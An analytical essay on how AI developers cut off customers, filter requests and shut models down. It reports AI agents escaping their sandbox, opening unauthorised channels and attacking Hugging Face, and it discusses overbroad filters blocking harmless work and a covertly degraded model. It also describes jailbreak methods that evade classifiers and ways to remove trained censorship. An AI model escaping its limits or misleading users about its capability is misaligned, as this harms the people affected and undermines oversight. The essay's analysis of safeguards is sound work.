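On 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, proposed 12 November as the last day, and said it would provide no new models in the meantime. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. It pointed out that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI's contract with Cursor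 gave it a limited period to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI said it was giving the longest notice the contract provided, and conceded that developers who used its models through Cursor would suffer most.

IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) pointed to another motive, arguing that the withdrawal turned access to models into "a competitive instrument" and strengthened Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. IDC also noted that developers could keep using OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own API keys, so the cutoff would have ended Cursor's role as a reseller without barring individual developers. That is equally consistent with a worry about what a large partner would do with bulk access and a wish to weaken a rival.

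The cutoff never took full effect. OpenAI extended the deadline on 12 November and on 2 December announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had renamed the tool Grok Build. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reported that the deal strengthened protections on how SpaceX could use the models and their outputs, and gave Grok Build the GPT-6 family, including the Astra model that OpenAI had meant to withhold. The companies did not disclose the financial terms. Clubic, a French technology site, complained in *OpenAI fait volte-face* that the new protections were too vague to show what would prevent another dispute. It also repeated guesses by TechCrunch, a technology news site, that OpenAI wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public and that SpaceX hoped to rent computing capacity to OpenAI. Neither guess has been confirmed.

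In June 2025, the coding tool Windsurf complained that Anthropic had cut nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice. At the time, the press was reporting that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Digitpatrox's *Popular AI apps get caught in the crosshairs of Anthropic and OpenAI* quotes Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, saying that the company had wanted to pay for the full capacity.

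### Why cutoffs lend themselves to coercion

Cutting off one customer costs the developer only that customer's fees and gives the others no reason to complain, whereas a global shutdown costs it all its revenue from the model and angers every customer. Because a cutoff is quick to reverse, the developer can offer to restore service in return for a concession. Sometimes the threat of a cutoff may be enough to win one. OpenAI obtained stronger terms from SpaceX while Cursor's existing service was still running, although outsiders can't know what OpenAI gave up in exchange.

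The harm to the target depends on how much it relies on the model. Suppose a hospital group has rebuilt its appointment system around a host's model and pays $1 million a year for it. A host that earns $10 billion a year would lose 0.01% of its revenue by cutting the group off, but the group would have to find another model, rewrite its software and test it while patients wait. Cursor was less exposed because it already offered models from Anthropic, Google and SpaceX.

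O'Brien and colleagues expected this dependence to grow as more people used models for more sensitive work. They worried that customers and shareholders would then press developers not to restrict a dangerous model. That pressure is strong when a restriction would affect thousands of businesses at once, but it may be weak when only one is affected, even though that business depends on the model just as much.

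A government can have users cut off without holding this power itself. Sanctions make it unlawful for companies to serve the people on a list, and export controls can bar whole nationalities, as in the June 2026 order that kept foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models. The company may have no objection to the customers it cuts off, but it complies because the government can act against its offices, staff and bank accounts.

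An example from ordinary software is the case of Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. In February 2025 President Trump ordered sanctions against the court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, and the US government put Khan on the sanctions list. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft denied that it had ever stopped or suspended its services to the court, and said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection. It did not deny that Khan himself had been disconnected, or make clear who had decided to disconnect him.

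Whoever made that decision, Khan lost a basic working tool because of sanctions against him, while his colleagues kept theirs. He could switch to another email provider fairly easily, but a business that has built a hosted model into its products would usually find switching harder. In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court planned to reduce its reliance on Microsoft by replacing the company's office software with openDesk, an open-source package developed in Germany.

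## Filtering what goes in and comes out

A content filter works the same way for every user, so it can stop a dangerous request from an account that has never caused trouble or from a banned user who has come back under another name. Hosts therefore rely on filters for requests that would be dangerous from almost anyone, such as a request for help making a nerve agent.

### Refusals in the weights and filters around them

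A model's trained refusals are part of its weights, while a filter is a separate program on the developer's servers. Someone who runs the weights on their own machine therefore gets the refusals, at least until they retrain the model, but not the filters.

Filters can make a large difference to what a model does, as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 show. The two share their weights but not all their filters. In the launch tests Anthropic published, Fable 5 made no progress on offensive hacking tasks, although the testers did not try to get round its filters. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos 5 was far better than the company's previous public model at tasks such as writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. Anyone who stole the weights would have Mythos 5, and Anthropic concedes that a determined and well-funded state could have a significant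 chance of reaching the unfiltered model's biological capabilities, for example by such a theft.

Trained refusals alone stop far fewer attacks than filters do. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested prompts from people who had competed for rewards by attacking a filtered model. About 16% of these prompts succeeded against a model with no refusal training, and about 14% against one trained to refuse. Adding an input filter cut the figure to 2%, and adding an output filter too cut it to 0.5%. The researchers think the 16% figure is low because the attackers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the safeguards.

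### Setting the threshold

A classifier scores each text for how likely it is to be harmful, and the service blocks everything above a threshold the developer has chosen. Suppose the engineer with the broken login script asks why it fails, and her question scores 0.2. She then asks how an attacker might get around her login page, because she wants to fix the weakness, and this question scores 0.5. A stranger's request for code to break into a particular company's login page scores 0.9.

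With a threshold of 0.7, the service blocks only the stranger. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 also blocks a more careful stranger, whose disguised request scores 0.5, but it blocks the engineer's second question too. No threshold can separate the engineer from the careful stranger, because their requests use nearly the same words.

Sharma and colleagues first decided how many harmless requests they were willing to block. They allowed their filters to add at most half a percentage point to the refusal rate in a collection of real multi-turn chatbot conversations, and set looser limits for two other collections. They then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within these limits. Setting the limits is as much a commercial judgement as a technical one, because they reflect how much annoyance a company thinks its customers will accept.

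Because harmful requests are rare, a filter with even a small error rate can block many more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. It stops 95 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones, more than 500 for each harmful one. Cutting the error rate on harmless requests to 0.05% would reduce the number wrongly blocked to about 5,000, while raising the catch rate to 99% would stop four more harmful requests.

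A blocked request is therefore weak evidence against the person who sent it. If every request in this example came from a different user and the host banned everyone whose request it blocked, about 99.8% of the bans would be mistakes. Checking the blocked requests by hand, at a minute each, would take one person about 835 hours.

The five harmful requests that get through matter more if the senders can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who made twenty attempts would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. But repeated blocks on one account are much stronger evidence of misuse than a single block, and monitoring can detect them. Sharma and colleagues also point out that a weapons project needs many answers. They assumed that an attacker as good as their best one has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, which makes the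 chance of getting detailed answers to all ten steps of a ten-step project about 0.6%. They offer this probability model only as an illustration, since real steps are neither independent nor equally hard.

### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025 and 2026

The rates in the example are close to those Anthropic reported in 2025. Sharma and colleagues start with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. Their rules on chemical weapons allow explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes requests and answers for each category. Software translates and rewords them and applies known jailbreak methods. The team then trains two classifiers on the results. The input classifier reads the whole request. The output classifier rescores the answer with every new token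 and cuts it off when the score crosses the threshold.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the first prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They sent in 113 reports of jailbreaks, but none of these got all ten answers in even half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. However, the prototype was unusable because it also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site.

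The researchers then used smaller classifiers and wrote a longer list of permitted subjects. They tested these on new jailbreaks about chemical weapons. The filters cut the success rate of these attempts against a Claude model trained to refuse from 86% to less than 5%. In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points. Running the model with the filters took 23.7% more computation than running it alone. The system refused users with chemistry questions more often than other users. When the researchers applied the same method to all four kinds of weapon, the system wrongly blocked about 1.74% of traffic, so covering more subjects led to more refusals of harmless requests.

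*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes two weaknesses that further testing exposed. Attackers could scatter pieces of a forbidden question through a long, innocent-looking text and have the model reassemble it. They could also get the model to answer in code words, which misled an output classifier that saw only the answer. Such tricks make the model less useful to the attacker. One cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%.

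Anthropic responded with a classifier that reads the question and answer together. It caught more attacks but cost 50% more to run, so Anthropic added a cheaper classifier that screens every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones. In the final design, a probe does the first check and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier. The system then combines the two scores.

| Filter system | Computing cost (older filters = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
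|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate input and output filters | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading question and answer together | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, full classifier for suspicious exchanges | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, probe and full classifier for suspicious exchanges | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is in cost, since the older filters add about 24% to the cost of running a model and the newest add less than 1%. The gain in security over the two middle designs is less certain because it rests on one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts, compared with two in 226,000 for the design in the second row. No attacker in the reward programme found a method that worked on all eight test questions against the final system. Experts outside the programme found such methods against the third design, though they needed a lot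 of effort and automated tools.

Anthropic compares its new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 rate of 0.38%, but the table lists only 0.073% for its own version of the older design, and the improvement is much smaller on that comparison. The refusal rate also includes justified refusals, though these are probably a tiny part if harmful requests are as rare as in the example above.

### The safety margin on Claude Fable 5

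Filters that refuse one request in 2,000 cover a few kinds of weapon. On Fable 5, Anthropic used filters to cover whole fields of work. In its June 2026 post on redeploying the model, Anthropic said it deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the "safety margin", and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

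Because of the margin, a jailbreak that shifts the classifier's judgement slightly gets the attacker an answer to something harmless that the filter would normally have blocked, while dangerous requests stay blocked. Anthropic put all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by then in this minor category. The margin also inconveniences everyone whose work resembles the dangerous kind. The engineer asking about her login page would probably be affected, and a classifier that Anthropic trained that month, after a report by Amazon researchers, flagged ordinary coding and debugging more often.

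At launch, Anthropic said the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This can't be compared with a share of individual requests, because a session can contain many. In the company's apps, a blocked request goes to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 and the user gets a notice. Developers who call the model from their own software get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set another model to take over. Biology was the broadest category, because Anthropic chose to reroute most biology and chemistry questions instead of holding the model back. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch the day after launch but not the following day.

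Anthropic later narrowed the filter. According to its paper *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff spent several weeks rewriting the filter's constitution, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, this cut the number of biology questions rerouted to another model by about 85%, mostly helping people who asked about lab results, symptoms or schoolwork. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design were still rerouted.

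Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the newest cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives. Part of the drop came from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities but not write exploits for them. False positives are judged against the developer's own rules, so a company can reduce the number by changing what it intends to block.

Filters also give developers a reason to keep more records. A classifier needs a message only while processing it, but the developer needs examples of past mistakes and attacks to improve the classifier. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, partly to find false positives. With Fable 5.1, it again let eligible customers use the model without having their data stored.

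### Answers that Anthropic weakened in secret

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On page 13 of the system card, it described a safeguard that users would not see. When asked for help with frontier LLM development, such as building the systems that train large language models or designing chips for them, Fable 5 would answer, but less well than it could.

In a passage reprinted on Willison's weblog (Willison, 2026), Anthropic listed three possible methods. It could alter the user's prompt, apply steering vectors (numbers added to the model's intermediate calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction), or use a small trained add-on that changes how the weights behave. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The safeguard combined filtering and patching, since it selected requests by their content and then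 answered them with a deliberately worse model.

Anthropic said it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. It also pointed out that its terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, said it was legitimate to want to keep competitors from using the model, even if the motive was mainly commercial, but that the secrecy was a serious mistake.

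Many researchers were less forgiving, and Goldman (2026) collected their reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, was appalled at losing access to leading models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the policy strengthened the argument that developers use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, who had worked at Anthropic, worried about the effect on people applying AI to cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Other critics were concerned that academics could no longer be sure a poor test score reflected the model's real ability.

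Late on Wednesday, Anthropic apologised. It kept the restriction, but requests that triggered it would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did. Willison welcomed the change but wished the company had dropped the category altogether.

In a statement that Willison also reprinted, Anthropic said it had chosen secrecy because users can probe a visible safeguard, which therefore has to be robust and takes time to build. An invisible one can be narrower and so block fewer harmless requests. This reasoning is sound, though limited. Users who get a notice after each block can reword the request until no notice appears, so the developer has to leave a wide margin around the subject, whereas users who get a slightly worse answer learn nothing from it. Anthropic therefore warned that users might see more false positives after the change.

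But secrecy also hides the developer's mistakes. If 0.03% of 10 million requests received a weakened answer, 3,000 people could be affected, and none could report a false positive because none would know about it. Anthropic expected very few errors, but it would have lacked the kind of feedback that exposed the protein question within a day. The secrecy also gave limited protection against the rivals it was aimed at, because Anthropic had described the safeguard in a public document and a competing laboratory could have given Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 the same tasks and compared the results. Ordinary researchers were less likely to have the time or money to do that.

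### DeepSeek's service and its downloaded weights

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that outsiders usually can't tell whether a closed model declined a request because of its training or because of a filter. R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, is a rare case where they can see the effects of both, because people can use it through DeepSeek's service or download the weights and run them elsewhere.

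DeepSeek's official app filters prompts and answers, and can interrupt or overwrite a reply about the 1989 Tiananmen protests or the status of Taiwan. Developers who call DeepSeek's servers directly also encounter filters, but rarely. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked R1 in Mandarin to comment on 646 topics on which the Chinese authorities had censored articles. The server returned the error "Content Exists Risk" for four topics and nothing for eight more. The model's weights cannot produce a server error, so at least those four blocks came from the service.

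In another 72 cases, R1's reasoning text named the subject but the final answer contained none of the key words from the question. This did not happen with any of the 20 comparison topics, such as the Suez Canal blockage. Qiu and colleagues could not tell whether something in the service had intervened between the reasoning and the answer. The 72 cases may include a few answers that referred to the subject with a euphemism.

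Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, found that DeepSeek's R1 still refused political prompts when others ran its released weights. They distinguished "global censorship", which most developers' models share, from "local censorship", which is specific to one model. To isolate the local kind, they discarded any prompt that one of three American models flagged as harmful and kept about 10,000 that R1 censored. Because the researchers selected prompts that R1 censored, the set shows what R1 avoids but not how often. To measure the rate more fairly, they wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics, and R1 censored all 30 on 66 of those topics.

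R1 rarely refused outright. In 97% of the collected cases it skipped its reasoning and gave a stock statement favourable to the Chinese government. A user who asks about the history of Taiwan's independence movement and gets a paragraph on national unity might not realise the question was blocked. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) also found refusals with missing reasoning in a 70-billion-parameter version of R1. But when the researchers forced the model to skip its reasoning, it refused only 3 of 100 requests, so the missing reasoning seems to be more a symptom of refusal than a cause.

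| What the user sees | Likely source | After someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The app interrupts or overwrites an answer | Filter on DeepSeek's service | Gone |
| The server returns an error instead of an answer | Filter on DeepSeek's service | Gone |
| The model skips its reasoning and gives a stock statement or a refusal | Training | Remains until somebody retrains the model or finds a way round it |
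| The reasoning names the subject but the answer avoids it | Unclear | Unclear |

The studies used different questions and mostly different languages, so the difference between their rates does not show how much of the censorship came from each source. Together they show that much of it remains after the filters are deleted, and removing the rest takes some work. The search company Perplexity retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts about censored subjects, and its version censored none of the 10,000 prompts. Naseh and colleagues got answers to about 98% of them without retraining, by supplying the opening words of the reasoning that R1 would otherwise have skipped.

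Training a model to censor in this way is even easier. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored examples about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary examples used to train another model. The model then censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Its scores on mathematics and science tests hardly changed, so a customer who relied on such tests would not have noticed the censorship. The model also censored answers on other Chinese political subjects that the added examples did not mention.

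### Weapons filters and opinion filters

Many people who dislike political censorship accept a filter that blocks instructions for making nerve agents. The technology does not limit such a filter to weapons, so they can have it without political censorship only if something else does. Sharma and colleagues present it as an advantage that rewriting the constitution adapts their classifiers to new threats, and they swapped one set of rules for another in their experiments. Somebody could replace "purifying restricted chemicals" with "criticising the central bank" and run the same training, much as Sangfor trained its filter on a political category.

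The scope of a filter can also grow for reasons unrelated to opinion. For several models, Anthropic's biological filter covered a narrow set of requests about weapons. With Fable 5, the company extended its filters to cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and frontier AI development. It gave a safety reason for each, but the last two also protect its business. No outside body had to approve these extensions or the later decision to narrow the biology filter.

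Filtering weapons help differs from filtering opinions in ways an outsider could use to check a filter. Whether an answer would help someone make a weapon is partly a technical question. Sharma and colleagues graded answers by counting how many specific details they shared with an unrestricted model's answers, and no comparable measure exists for an unacceptable opinion. Developers also largely agree about weapons, so an auditor could borrow the method of Naseh and colleagues and send a filter's blocked requests to several other companies' models. If those models all answered, the developer would have to explain why its filter blocked the requests.

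That check would have flagged both R1's stock statements and Fable 5's restriction on AI development. It would fail if every developer in the comparison was subject to the same censorship law. The prompts also need to be chosen carefully, because a request can be both political and harmful. Naseh and colleagues first tried an existing collection of prompts about the Chinese Communist Party, but OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of them, often because the prompts asked for something harmful.

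A filter can have a low refusal rate and still block a subject entirely. Suppose a political subject makes up 0.03% of requests and a host blocks all of them. The host would refuse a smaller share of traffic than Anthropic's weapons filters do, but nobody could use the model to discuss the subject. If the model received 10 million requests a day, the host would refuse 3,000 of them.

The separation therefore has to come from the rules and from control over changes to them, including whether the developer publishes them. Telling users when a filter has acted also helps. If every block came with a notice naming the category, the first person to ask about a newly forbidden political subject would see that the category existed. If the filter instead worked as Anthropic originally planned for AI development requests, that person would get a poor answer and might blame the model. For this purpose,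 a visible filter is safer than a hidden, more precise one, even if it blocks too much.

Giving up filters altogether would be a poor way to prevent censorship. A developer can still train its model to avoid a political subject, and much of R1's censorship was in its weights. Dropping filters would also weaken protection against misuse. In Anthropic's 2025 test, refusal training stopped only 14% of the chemical weapons jailbreaks, and filters stopped most of the rest.

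## Shutting a model down for everyone

A global shutdown doesn't require the developer to single out particular requests or users, so it suits cases where the model itself misbehaves or where nobody yet knows which requests or users are dangerous. It can be as mild as refusing all requests for an hour or as drastic as destroying the weights.

### Degrees of shutdown

| Measure | What may keep running | How the developer reverses it |
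|---|---|---|
| Stop serving: the developer's servers reject all requests for the model | Copies at cloud resellers, copies the developer uses for research, and programs the model has already started on other computers | Accepts requests again, within minutes if the model is still loaded |
| Withdraw from cloud resellers as well | The developer's research copies and programs already started | Each reseller has to offer the model again |
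| Power off the servers or cut their network connection | Copies in other data centres | Restarts the machines and everything else that ran on them |
| Delete the weights | Stolen copies, forgotten backups | Cannot, unless a backup survives; training again would produce a somewhat different model |

A developer can stop serving a model without anyone else's agreement, but resellers retire models on their own schedules. Claude 3 Haiku stayed on Amazon's Bedrock for nearly five months after Anthropic retired it. A reseller would presumably act faster in an emergency, but the developer would still have to wait for another company's staff to remove the model.

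Ending public service doesn't affect the copies a developer uses internally. OpenAI has paused internal use separately. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave some staff a model built for long tasks, then paused access after seeing failures that its tests had missed. OpenAI wrote new tests, added monitoring that follows a whole task instead of single steps, and restored limited access. After the attack on Hugging Face described below, it paused one kind of training on the latest models it meant to release. Some other research resumed under stronger controls.

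In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, calls cutting the power technically trivial at one site, where "you literally unplug a cable", but almost impossible worldwide. The people doing it also need to know where the model is running.

Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that manufacturers could build the switch into data-centre chips that would stop working unless they received a message from the authorities every minute. OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, also wants kill switches in hardware. According to TechRadar's *The models are really devious*, he warned that today's safety software is designed on the assumption that people can always switch a model off. Nitzberg's design would stop a model whose operators had lost control of it. But any failure of the signal would cause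 an outage, and whoever sent the signal could shut models down by withholding it.

Deleting a model is rarely the best response to an emergency, because it destroys the main evidence of what went wrong. But once the model is deleted, nobody can steal the developer's copy or force the developer to switch it back on.

### OpenAI's Control Room

On 9 November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for tracking and stopping models on its research infrastructure. The system covers every research job that uses model output, including training, testing and data processing, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. It is not used to shut down ChatGPT. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI runs its public models on more centralised systems, which already had tools for taking a model down.

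Each research job registers with Control Room and gets an ID number. If the job lets a model act as an agent, OpenAI requires an approved safety case, a written argument that the work is safe enough to run. The job sends its number with every request to the inference engine, the software that runs the model on the company's chips. Before answering, the engine checks that Control Room still permits the job. When a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the number as stopped, and the engine rejects the job's next request.

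OpenAI put the check in the engine because research code is scattered across the company and changes often, whereas all model output passes through a few uniform engines. The check therefore doesn't depend on the job's code. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explains that this code keeps running after a stop but gets no more answers from the model. A script that an agent had already started, or a program it had left on someone else's computer, could therefore keep running.

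A stop takes effect within 35 seconds. OpenAI attributes the delay to a cache, a temporary store of recent permissions that means Control Room doesn't have to handle every request. A stopped job can keep using a stored permission until it expires. OpenAI wants to eliminate the delay. If a job ran 1,000 agents that each wrote 50 tokens a second, they could produce up to 1.75 million more tokens before the stop took effect.

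If Control Room breaks down, the engines refuse all requests until it returns. Without this rule, anyone who could crash Control Room, possibly including a model trying to avoid a shutdown, could make every job impossible to stop. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, the rule already applied to research on the most advanced models and would extend to the rest within days. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system.

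Under this rule, one fault can halt all of OpenAI's model research. The company can accept that more easily for its own researchers, who lose some time, than a hospital could for its appointment system.

The evidence for how well Control Room works comes from OpenAI. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the company has published no independent test results. It also hasn't said how often it has used the system to stop a job, or how many of those stops were false alarms.

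### How long OpenAI took to find its own agents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when agents got round the restrictions meant to keep them off the internet. According to CIOL, they exploited weaknesses in shared research infrastructure, set up unauthorised communication channels and reached systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

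The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to a technical report OpenAI published that August, the company found on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. A 35-second switch would have saved OpenAI some time after that discovery but none before it, because a developer has to know that a model caused the harm before it can decide to shut that model down.

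In September the delay came later in the process. An internal research model found a gap in its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the monitoring system detected this and a reviewer acknowledged the alert. But the run did not stop automatically as it should have, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. Control Room would help much more in such a case, if someone gave the order to shut the model down.

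OpenAI also has a rule for deciding when to pause. When a monitor raises an alert, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The September run went on for about five times that long. Making a pause the default matters because early alerts are usually ambiguous.

Detecting a problem also takes far more computing than stopping a job. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, software reads the reasoning a model writes before it acts, classifiers examine the model's internal state, and an automated investigator follows up on anything suspicious. OpenAI has not said what share of its total computing it monitors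 this way.

### The cost to people who depend on a model

OpenAI's researchers can restart a job that Control Room has stopped by mistake, but customers of a public model may have nothing to restart. The company behind the engineer's coding assistant could switch to an older model from the same host, but it may share the fault, and it would be no safer if the trouble lay in the host's servers. Switching to another developer's model works at short notice only if the company has already connected and tested it. If many businesses switched on the same day, the other developer might not have enough computers to serve them all.

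Vermeer doubts that companies would use even a simple, reliable switch, because a shutdown would hurt them competitively and disrupt their operations. A developer that waits for certainty gives the model more time to do harm, but customers immediately notice the damage from a needless shutdown.

Developers are much more willing to end a model's service for ordinary commercial reasons. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the same day. Many users objected, some because they had grown attached to the older model's personality, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT after all, and it did so about two weeks later, on 13 February. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which amounts to 100,000 people for every 100 million users.

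Retiring GPT-4o was the mildest kind of shutdown, and it did not cover every customer, because developers could still call the model from their own software at that point. OpenAI could easily reverse its first attempt because it still had the weights and the servers. It also had a newer model to offer the users it was moving. In an emergency, the dangerous model may be the newest one, and customers who lose it may go to a competitor. This helps explain why a company might retire a popular model on schedule but hesitate to suspend a dangerous one.

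### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would let the government order a shutdown. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would amend the Homeland Security Act of 2002. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) is the sponsors' summary.

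The bill applies to a system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing at US cloud prices, but only if the company also offers it to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from it. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt.

According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill would require a company it covers to be able to stop processing new requests and to shut the model down completely. The company would also have to be able to restrict users' access, block suspicious accounts, reduce the model's computing power and disable individual capabilities. The bill therefore covers user cutoffs and some patching as well as global shutdown, so a company could not comply with a global shutdown switch alone.

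The secretary of homeland security could issue an emergency order after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitors or pursuing a goal its developer never intended. They also include unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The order would have to be proportionate, so officials might first tell a company to limit access or disable one capability. They could also require it to move dependent services to a backup system or an earlier version.

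The company would carry out the order itself, and the government would get no direct access to its servers. The company would also have to preserve the weights and records and notify affected users where possible. Officials could check compliance through audits and inspections.

Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. For a company that barely met the revenue test, the larger fine would take about two weeks' revenue from the system for each day of defiance. If the system earned $20 billion a year, the same fine would take less than nine hours' revenue, so the largest developers might be able to afford to defy an order for a while.

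The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face breach that prompted it. The bill is about public services, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The breach began in such a test, during a company's research, and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

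Detection would be a problem for the government too. Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident, and officials could hardly order a shutdown over an incident they had not heard about. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes shorter deadlines elsewhere. California requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, New York's law sets 72 hours for safety incidents, and a voluntary European code allows two days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Even these deadlines can't help before the company discovers the incident.

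Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks a government very probably couldn't use such a law quickly enough against an intrusion. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he predicts that officials are more likely to misuse it. He also expects companies to do no more than the law requires and stop competing on safety. The July attack supports his point about speed, since it was over before OpenAI knew whose agents were involved. It doesn't show that a switch would be useless against a slower problem, or against a system that kept causing harm after its discovery.

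On 26 November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-ranking post, wanted a vote before the Congress ended on 3 January. If it doesn't pass by then, a member will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control the new Congress, and the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes support for mandatory kill switches in both parties. But President Trump would have to sign a bill or Congress would have to override his veto, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes him as hostile to anything that might hinder the industry.

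### Objections in Britain and in Lawfare

The British government has rejected calls for an AI kill switch, according to *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026). In the rest of the headline quotation, these systems are "created in the US". The objection is essentially that a British switch would not stop a system built in another country.

This is a good argument against relying on a national switch for protection from a dangerous system abroad. Britain could order data centres on its own territory to power off and foreign hosts to stop serving British users. The second order would amount to a user cutoff for a whole country, and the model would keep running elsewhere. The argument is weaker for harm done through a service used in Britain. If a hosted model were giving dangerous instructions to British hospitals, cutting off British access would help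 even if the model kept running in Virginia.

The US government has more reach over American developers, so the objections there concern how it would use the power. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026), an October article in the legal publication Lawfare, said that lawmakers wanted kill switches but had left it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.

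The House bill would let the secretary of homeland security decide when to shut a model down. That may not reassure people who distrust the current secretary. Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, wrote that the catch is that the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch.

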